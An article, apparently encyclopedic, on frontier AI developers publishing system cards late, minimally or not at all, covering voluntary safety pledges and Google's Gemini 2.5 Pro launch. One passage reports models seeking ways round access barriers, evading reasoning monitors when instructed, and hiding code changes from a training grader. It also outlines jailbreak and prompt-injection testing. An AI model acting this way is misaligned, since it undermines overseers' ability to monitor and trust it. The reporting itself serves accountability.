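# Missing, delayed and minimal system cards at frontier AI launches and updates

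## What a system card is and when it appears

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model for safety, what it found, and what safeguards it added. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while Google, xAI and Meta usually call theirs a model card. Developers normally publish the card on launch day. Outsiders often have little else to go on, because most public data on model safety come from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Between 2024 and 2026, however, several developers launched or updated frontier models (the most capable of their time) with no card, with a card published after the public could already use the model, or with a card that had too little detail for outsiders to check.

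### From model card to system card

The practice began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which suggested that every released machine-learning model should come with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. The record had nine sections: details of the model, intended use, factors that might change its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper called for separate results for each group of people, because a good average score can hide bad results for some of them. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and other researchers then showed that the errors fell disproportionately on groups such as darker-skinned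 women. Developers could give minimal information on training data where more was impossible, and they did not have to reveal proprietary techniques.

A chatbot combines a model with filters, standing instructions and tools, so a description of the model alone misses much of what can go wrong. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the wider idea as "System-Level Transparency". Meta's own 22 system cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see, which is far from what OpenAI means by the term. *system cards go hard*, from the software-testing company Promptfoo, says the present kind "possibly" began with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed. The terms "model card" and "system card" no longer mark a difference in content. Google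 DeepMind's *Model cards* page defines its cards as overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated", and the recent ones include safety tests, so "system card" can serve for all of these documents.

### What a full card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of a long system card. It describes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 as its most capable model at the time. The card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an outside comparison of 28 cards from nine developers.

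The training summary is the shortest part and gives almost no detail about which data OpenAI used. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets", filtered them to reduce personal information, and then taught the model to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

Tests for harmful output come next. OpenAI ran the model on difficult conversations modelled on real use, without the finished product's filters, and measured how often its answers stayed within policy. It also checked whether the model refused harmless requests. Because the company chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, the scores do not estimate how often ordinary users get a harmful answer.

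In adversarial testing, testers try to break the model, for example with a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get round its refusals. In one test, OpenAI let automated attackers adapt over several turns and gave them *n* attempts. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This is a strict standard, because if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, a model would pass a 100-attempt test only about 37% of the time. The card also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems, ran 1,810 such attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

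Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. OpenAI concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, so it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. The amount of testing varies by model. Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests to assess the weapons-related ability of its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, and omitted its usual trials with human experts and participants because the model was not at the frontier.

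Misbehaviour seen in testing is the part of a system card that outsiders would find hardest to discover for themselves. OpenAI found that Astra looked for a way round a warning or access barrier in 19% of test runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had at times hidden code changes from the automated grader during training. When Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise records of such sessions, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

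The remaining part describes safeguards, which for Astra included encryption of the stored model, monitoring of its tool use, and a stricter refusal boundary for users OpenAI had flagged as high-risk.

Developers largely choose how much outside testing their cards contain. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it has worked with the American and British government institutes and with the independent evaluators METR and Apollo, and that it includes their findings "where possible and relevant". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that 36 of the 122 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude 4 dealt with severe risks, 29 with assessing the model's alignment and two with external evaluations.

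### Addenda, technical reports and frameworks

An addendum is a short supplement to an existing card, covering a new version or product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives new scores for harmful content, jailbreaks and images, and reports slight regressions on harassment and sexual content. It refers the reader to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards and covers dangerous capabilities in a single paragraph, so it needs to be read with the original card.

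A technical report is a longer paper on a model or model family. It usually focuses on design, training and performance, though it may include safety results, and it may appear well after launch. A developer with no system card may point to its technical report instead. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* counts Cohere's report on its Command A model among the documents in which safety reasoning becomes public.

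A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Nine companies' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework defines "Critical" before anyone has tested a particular model, and the system card reports the finding that Astra reached it. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes the steps between the two as evaluations, safeguard design, internal review and "selective disclosure", so the card includes only part of the internal record.

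Some developers spread system card material over several publications. Google issued a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on the tests that its framework requires. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines the two together. Anthropic puts its broader assessment of catastrophic risk in periodic Risk Reports. Before calling a card minimal, a reader has to check whether the missing part is in a companion document and whether that document was public at launch.

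### The stages of release

Companies usually release a model in stages, starting with their own staff. OpenAI limited Astra to a restricted internal deployment before letting staff use it more widely as a coding assistant, and described the controls in the system card. The internal stage can last a long time, and the strongest models may never be released. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies were struggling to control internal systems more powerful than those they had released.

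The developer next gives restricted access to testers or customers it picks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI had promised in *path to astra* to publish the card "at launch", and did so on the day limited access began.

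Developers also make experimental or preview releases, which the public can use although the developer does not yet call the model finished. A model may keep that label permanently. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, and Google's list of model cards has a footnote about this but no card for the model.

When a developer releases a model through a programming interface (API), other companies can build it into their own products, where the developer's chat-app safeguards may not apply, so the system card may need new information. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and added the API safeguards a day later, according to the page-tracking service ConductAtlas.

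At general availability, the developer declares the model finished and supported for all customers. Updates follow. In the month after launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfigured test, and added appendices on two smaller GPT-6 models and a new agent product. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed full cards, addenda and notices of monthly updates together. Developers may skip stages or take two at once.

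### Missing, late and minimal

A system card is missing if the developer has not published one, and late if the developer published it after the public could use the model. Publication lag is the number of days between first public access and the first published card. Public access begins when anyone can sign up, even for a fee; access for hand-picked customers does not count. Developers can publish missing cards later, so any count of missing cards is accurate only for the day it was made.

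How late a system card is depends on which date counts as the release. Suppose a company gives a new model to its staff on 2 February and to thirty chosen firms on 2 March. It opens the model to everyone in its chat app as a "preview" on 25 March, adds it to its API on 8 April, and declares general availability on 20 May. It publishes the card on 6 May.

| Stage counted as release | Date | Days from that stage to the card |
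|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 2 February | 93 |
| Restricted access | 2 March | 65 |
| Preview in the chat app | 25 March | 42 |
| API | 8 April | 28 |
| General availability | 20 May | −14 |

A critic can call this card six weeks late, while the company can say it published the card two weeks before release, and both have their dates right. Under the definition above, the lag is 42 days, because from 25 March anybody could use the model and be harmed by it. This definition ignores risks that arise while only staff have access. Companies do not all use the same starting point in their public pledges, which is one reason disputes about lateness are hard to settle.

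A card's original publication date can be hard to recover. Google's list has one column for the "published or updated date", so a revision replaces the original date. Seven cards in its Gemma family, including those for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, are dated 25 February 2025, which is almost certainly not the launch date of all seven models. Outsiders need archived copies of the page to work out how long after launch an older model's card appeared.

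"Minimal", the least exact of the terms, describes a card without enough detail for a reader to check its safety claims. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a typical card that warns the model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the model was tested for it, what failures occurred, or which attacks defeated the safeguards. A card's length is a poor guide to whether it is minimal. Among the 100 cards scored for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% covered the technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. How much detail is enough depends on what the reader is trying to check.

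### What a card makes possible, and what its absence proves

Businesses and programmers can use a card to learn where a model fails and what extra protection to build around it. Outside researchers can use it to find a fault and press for a repair. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenAI's card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of such images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other reported groups. Rival makers publish no cards, so outsiders know of OpenAI's defect but cannot tell whether other classifiers do better.

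A card also gives critics a definite claim to test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major cards on his blog, disputed Anthropic's judgement in its Claude Mythos 5.2 card that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomous research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate concerned a different, unreleased model, which he considers reasonably close in ability, so it supports his objection but does not settle it.

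Checking a claim this way is easier than repeating the test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on internal test software, large amounts of computing power or model settings that the public API does not offer, and that the same is true across the industry.

The absence of a system card does not show that the developer ran no tests, because testing comes before the card is written. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, consists of results from "pre-deployment evaluations" that existed before the card did. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audited 14 widely used image and video generators, found that Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma still had no card, and warned that missing documentation does not imply missing safeguards.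 A developer's assurance that it tested a model is not proof either, because it gives outsiders no results to examine. Anyone can check a company's website to verify that it has published no tests, but showing that it ran none takes evidence from inside the company, whether from its staff, a regulator with access or the developer's own admission.

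## What developers promised to publish, and by when

Before any law required a safety report at release, developers had voluntarily promised to publish one. The main texts are the White House commitments of July 2023, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In September 2026 six companies also agreed to a White House accord on "super intelligence". To judge whether a company has broken one of these promises, a critic has to know which models the promise covers, when the report is due, what it must contain, and what the company may leave out.

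### Who signed

The White House set out the July 2023 commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that agreed to them. Eight more companies made commitments on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The second group's version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), still refers to public transparency reports but makes information sharing between companies subject to privacy law and existing contracts.

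Nobody signed the Hiroshima code in this way. The G7 governments issued it on 30 October 2023, according to *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. Organisations can choose whether to endorse it.

The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government, which announced the pledge jointly with South Korea. One press report puts the summit in February. Sixteen companies signed the pledge at the summit, and METR counted four more by March 2025.

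| Text | Date | Companies that signed | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, first group | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | No |
| White House commitments, second group | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | In first group | No |
| Hiroshima code | October 2023 | None; open to endorsement | n/a | n/a |
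| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes |

xAI is on neither of the 2023 lists. Of these pledges, a critic of its models before September 2026 can therefore hold it only to Seoul, which has less to say about model reports than the White House text that Meta signed.

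### Which models count

Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a covered model must surpass. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4, and most of the large developers' later models exceed it, probably including small ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5. If it means the day of each launch, the threshold rises with the industry, and a company would not have to publish a report for a new model that is less powerful than a rival's.

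The named products support the first reading, in which the bar is fixed at GPT-4. But the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and a fixed bar would eventually have covered almost everything they sold, which does not fit well with the word "frontier". The companies also did not agree on a way to measure "overall" power, so it is unclear whether the commitments cover a model that leads at programming but trails at everything else.

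The Seoul definition of frontier AI is a little wider than the White House one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This includes a model that only equals the best, whereas the White House text requires it to be better. Models clearly behind the leaders are excluded, but the definition sets no benchmark score or amount of computing power, so the company again decides which models those are.

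The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems" but does not define that term further.

Both 2023 texts also limit which releases need a report. The White House signatories promised reports for new "significant" public releases, and the Hiroshima code uses nearly the same phrase, but neither text defines "significant". A company that updates a chatbot already in use can accept that the underlying model is covered and still argue that the update is not new or not significant.

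### By what date

None of the three texts sets a date for a model report. The White House signatories promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", but did not say whether a report would come before, with or after the release.

It is still reasonable to argue that the companies meant to publish by launch. According to the introduction to the commitments, a company has a duty to establish that a product is safe before the public can use it, which includes testing its systems and making the results public. In the item on reports, the companies also acknowledged that people should understand the limits of the systems they use, and a report published in a model's third month doesn't help people who use it in the first. The weakness of this argument is that the introduction states principles, while the numbered promise does not include the word "before".

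The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025. That deadline didn't cover system cards. For individual models, they promised to assess risks "before deploying that model or system", which set a deadline only for testing. A company that tested a model in April, launched it in May and published the results in August would have kept that promise.

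The Hiroshima code likewise calls for testing before deployment and sale, and recommends keeping reports up to date. The only date connected with it is for a voluntary OECD questionnaire on how organisations apply the code. The first answers were due by 15 April 2025, with later ones welcome at any time (IEU Monitoring, 2025). Twenty organisations had responded when Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) summarised the results in *How are AI developers managing risks?* The questionnaire, which the OECD estimates takes three to four hours to complete, covers a company's practices as a whole and does not produce a report on any particular model.

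The missing date matters more because none of the texts defines "deployment" or "release", so it is unclear which event to count from. Take the imaginary company from the previous section, which gave its model to staff on 2 February, opened a public preview on 25 March and declared general availability on 20 May. If staff use counts as deployment, the Seoul promise required a risk assessment by 2 February. If only general availability counts, the company had another 107 days, and anybody could have used the model for the last eight weeks of that period before the company had assessed it. Google made an argument of this kind about its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

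So a late card does not clearly breach the wording of any of these pledges. Even a missing card is hard to call a breach, since the company can say that the card is on its way. A critic can answer that people ordinarily read an undated promise as one to be kept within a reasonable time, and that a report on a model the company has already withdrawn is of little use. I find this persuasive for a delay of many months and much less so for one of two weeks, and the pledges give no guidance on delays in between. A company's own dated promise is far easier to check. When OpenAI promised to publish the GPT-6 Astra card "at launch", outsiders could compare the card's publication date with the launch date.

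### What the report must contain

The White House text is the most specific. A report should include the company's safety evaluations, significant performance limitations that affect where the model is fit for use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Testing has to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and the model's ability to copy itself. The text sets no standard of detail, so a company could write one vague sentence about each item and claim to have covered the list.

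The Hiroshima list is almost the same as the White House list, with human rights added, but it begins with "for example", so every item is optional. Unlike the White House text, it sets a standard of quality, which is that reports should contain "meaningful information" clear enough for users and the businesses that deploy the system to interpret its output. A card that only warns of possible harmful content would struggle to meet that standard.

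The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would implement eight "current best practices", which are the eight White House commitments in their original order, each shortened to a phrase. The sixth is to publicly report capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The shortened version omits the White House promise of a report for each significant release and the details of what the report should include.

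The central question for xAI is whether its commitment to "best practice" required a system card for each major model. Critics can argue that it did, because this was the best practice in May 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing such cards. xAI could reply that it never agreed to a report per model, and that a page listing a model's abilities and intended uses satisfies the phrase. The wording alone supports xAI's reading, though the origin of the phrase supports its critics.

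Critics can also cite paragraph VII of the Seoul text, in which companies promised "public transparency" on how they implement the other paragraphs. Those paragraphs include assessing each frontier model before deployment, so the promise could mean publishing every assessment or only describing once how the company does them. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, but promised to explain such changes in public updates. Under either reading of paragraph VII, a company that stopped publishing system cards without explanation would have trouble showing that it had kept this second promise.

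### What a company may leave out

The exception in the White House commitments is narrow. Companies promised to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The qualification appears in a parenthesis about safety evaluations, so it does not excuse omitting the performance limits or the discussion of bias, let alone publishing nothing.

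The Hiroshima code's caveat protecting intellectual property is in the action on sharing information with other companies, governments and researchers. The action on public transparency reports does not include it, only softer phrases such as "as appropriate".

The Seoul commitments have the broadest exception. Companies need not be transparent where transparency would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". The wording is ambiguous. If the proportionality test applies only to commercial information, a company may withhold anything that raises risk at all, however useful it would be to the public. If the test also applies to risk, the company must weigh the risk against the public benefit each time. Under either reading, the company itself judges whether the exception applies.

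The exception applies only "insofar as" disclosure would do harm, so a company relying on it should withhold only the harmful parts of a report. Suppose a model gave testers real help with one step in growing a dangerous pathogen. The company could fairly withhold the question and the answer, since publishing them would raise the risk. It should still publish that it ran the test and that the model crossed the threshold, which would hardly raise the risk.

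Companies that withhold details from the public "should still share" them with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers this clause alongside the promise to assess risks during training, and asks who should receive what at that early stage. It is hard to hold companies to the clause because outsiders usually cannot see whether they shared the details privately.

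None of these exceptions covers timing, so a company can use them to justify a less detailed report but not a delayed one.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", in which "super intelligence" means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, representing Microsoft and Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

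The accord contains no promise to publish a report on any model. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers" in full. Under them, a company runs internal controls on its models, covering areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal team and then an independent auditor or evaluator check that the controls work, and a committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports. The signatories expect these steps to give the public confidence, but the accord requires no public document. An audit report would not replace a system card even if a company published it, because the auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, and controls can work well on a model whose abilities the company has never described to outsiders.

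The accord gives equally little detail on the other questions. Its opening, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" but does not define a frontier model. The signatories set no date for any of the four layers and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, did not choose a common auditor or testing method.

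The strength of the companies' commitment even to the controls is open to dispute. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator of national-security agreements with companies, objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" implement the layers, and use "will" only of their future meetings. The article is clearly right that the accord is less detailed than the 2023 commitments. But "noncommittal" is slightly too harsh, because in the closing line, which the article does not mention, the companies call themselves "committed to doing this". Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall argues in effect that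 companies may define safety on their own terms and face no consequences for a breach.

The July 2023 commitments were to last until regulations replaced them, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the accord as voluntary self-policing. The accord therefore does not end those commitments, and they still apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI unless some other regulation has replaced them.

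By then, American developers were also showing models to the government before release, broadly in line with the Seoul clause on trusted actors. Trump had ordered a voluntary review scheme in June 2026, and officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July. But the White House did not publish the framework for judging the models (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump in a coalition letter to release it. At that point, outsiders could not read the government's findings or the criteria behind them.

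## Launches labelled experimental or preview: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first system card 22 days later. Anyone could sign up to use the model at launch, but Google called it "experimental" and gave that as the reason for not publishing a card. The dispute that followed was mostly over whether a developer can postpone its safety report by describing a public model as unfinished.

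### From launch to final card

In Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called the model the company's "most intelligent" and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Koray Kavukcuoglu was then chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. On launch day, Google made the model available in Google AI Studio, a website for software developers, and to Gemini Advanced subscribers in the Gemini app. Four days later, Google opened it to the app's free users, according to 9to5Google.

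Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, criticised the release the same week, calling it one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noting that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a card (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

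In the meantime, Google began selling access to the model through a paid "public preview" on 4 April, as SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025) reported. Until then, developers could send only 25 requests a day. Customers in the top paid tier could now send 2,000 a minute with no daily limit.

Google published the first card on 16 April. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific safety tests, according to TIME. It released updated versions of the model on 6 May and 5 June, and declared the 5 June version generally available, unchanged, on 17 June, according to *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025). Google last updated the card on 27 June, according to its list of model cards.

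The full version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 17 June, and Google's post announcing it, *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, already referred readers to the longer technical report. Measured from general availability, then, the report was on time. Press accounts differ on when it appeared. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, put it in late June, "months after the full version was released".

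The table gives the number of days from each possible release date to each publication. A negative number means Google published before that date.

| What Google published | Date (2025) | From public launch, 25 March | From paid preview, 4 April | From general availability, 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First card | 16 April | 22 | 12 | −62 |
| Added document with test results | 28 April | 34 | 24 | −50 |
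| Technical report | 17 June | 84 | 74 | 0 |
| Last update of the card | 27 June | 94 | 84 | 10 |

Google published the card 22 days after public access to the model began on 25 March, and 18 days after the model became free to ordinary users of the app. This was two months before general availability. These figures do not cover the May and June versions of the model, because Google's list does not show whether the company revised the card when it released them.

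### The experimental label

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April. According to TIME's summary of the interview, she said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects users' feedback and improves the model before its production launch. She said Google would publish the card at that launch and had already run safety tests.

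This argument has some merit, because test results for an unfinished version may mislead people about the finished one, and Google did change Gemini 2.5 Pro twice before general availability. Google also used data from people who tried the free version to improve its products, but not data from paying customers, as the programmer Simon Willison noted when the paid preview opened.

Almost anyone could use the model, and Google limited only how much each person could use it. Within days, Google had offered it to all of the Gemini app's free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, saying in a post on X that it wanted to put the model "into more people's hands asap". A limit of 25 requests a day keeps a business from building a product on the model, but it does much less to stop someone who wants help with one step of making a weapon, since that may take only a few questions. By 17 April,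 when *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) described the new card, Google had also said it was making the model widely available to American college students.

The paid preview weakened the argument further. VentureBeat described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first experimental Google model with billing and higher rate limits, so for 12 days the company was charging for a model that had no card. The paid model was essentially the one Google had launched in March. The two versions Willison listed on 4 April both had the date 25 March in their names. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), released on 16 April, takes its benchmark scores from the experimental version. Google could therefore have published most of the card's test results at launch, if the tests were complete by then, as both the spokesperson and Doshi said. In that case, only writing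 the card and getting it approved internally would explain the delay.

A larger gap in Doshi's rule is that a model may never have a production launch. Gemini 2.0 Pro never left the experimental stage. According to Willison, Google retired it in favour of 2.5 Pro, so the launch that would have triggered a card never took place.

Google did not apply the rule strictly to Gemini 2.5 Pro either, since it published the card 62 days before general availability. It may have counted the paid preview as the production launch, or the criticism may have led it to publish sooner. The word "forthcoming" on 2 April is consistent with both explanations.

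### One full report per model family

On the first page of the preview card, Google gave a further reason for publishing less at launch. It said it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", and that the next would follow the general availability of the 2.5 series. Separate reports on dangerous capabilities would appear "at regular cadences", with one "coming soon". The card was meant to give only essential information, such as known limitations and safety performance.

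Because models in a family share much of their design and training, the policy saves a company from writing much the same long report three times when it releases a large model, a fast one and a cheap one within a few months. Readers might also find one thorough report easier to use than several overlapping ones.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, objected that under the policy Google might no longer publish separate test results for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a narrower purpose such as programming or cybersecurity. He said these versions can behave very differently from the base model, Kahn and Nolan reported. A report on the base model would not cover such differences. For example, a model trained to find flaws in software may be much more useful to a hacker than the base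 model, and extra training can weaken a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests even when the developer did not intend it.

Google's later practice partly addresses this objection. Its list has separate cards for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and a joint card for Gemini 2.5 Flash and its image-making version, so specialised versions were documented. But a card is the shorter of Google's two documents, and the once-per-family rule applies to the longer one. Bankston's concern still applies when a specialised version has a dangerous ability that its card covers only briefly.

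The policy also depends on what counts as a family, which Google did not define. In the same card, the company promised a report for "the 2.5 series" and then described Gemini 2.5 Pro as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series". Unless each new version number starts a new family and so brings a full report, Google could release a much stronger model and refer readers to a report on an older one.

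Regular reports on dangerous capabilities do not solve the timing problem. If a company publishes them every three months, a model launched the day after one report may not be covered for almost three months. That schedule would suit a company whose models change slowly, but Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in under eleven weeks.

Bankston also suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing, because the first card gave no results from adversarial testing, or "red-teaming". Google's statements contradict this, and nothing published since has confirmed it. He said Google might instead have a policy of withholding results until a model was open to all its users, which is close to the rule Doshi had described two weeks earlier. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

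### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories include Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. PauseAI's volunteers had written to their own MPs asking them to sign.

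The signatories accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, and called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that Google had released the model without a safety report, that the card which followed was minimal, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. They rejected the experimental label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

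They made three requests of Google DeepMind:

1. define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed;
2. publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
3. state, for each release, which government agencies and independent bodies are testing the model, and when.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. Google also named three other testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This met part of the third request, for this model only, 157 days after launch. In the replies that TIME and Fortune quoted, Google did not define deployment or give a timetable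 for reports.

Google added that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release. The institute did test Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Google said, but its findings cannot have influenced the decision to launch. Google had already shared earlier generations of Gemini with the institute.

The letter's signatories wrote that the first card appeared "a month later", but it took 22 days. They did not mention the test results Google added on 28 April or the June technical report, although PauseAI included both in its separate background paper. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had made a similar comparison with cars and planes in April. These comparisons suit a company that skips its tests, but Google says it ran them.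 The stronger complaint is that nobody outside the company could check this for several weeks.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, acknowledged that other companies also appeared to have broken their promises. He told TIME that his group had chosen Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Whether Google broke its pledges

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly a covered model. The White House commitments apply to models "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier, and Google claimed in its launch post that Gemini was in the lead. In the benchmark table of the April card, Gemini trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a test of repairing real software (63.8% against 70.3%) and GPT-4.5 on a test of factual knowledge (52.9% against 62.5%), but came first on most of the rest. The Seoul definition only requires a model to match the most advanced ones. Neither text exempts experimental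 models, and it is difficult to see how a release to hundreds of millions of people would not be "significant", as the White House commitments also require.

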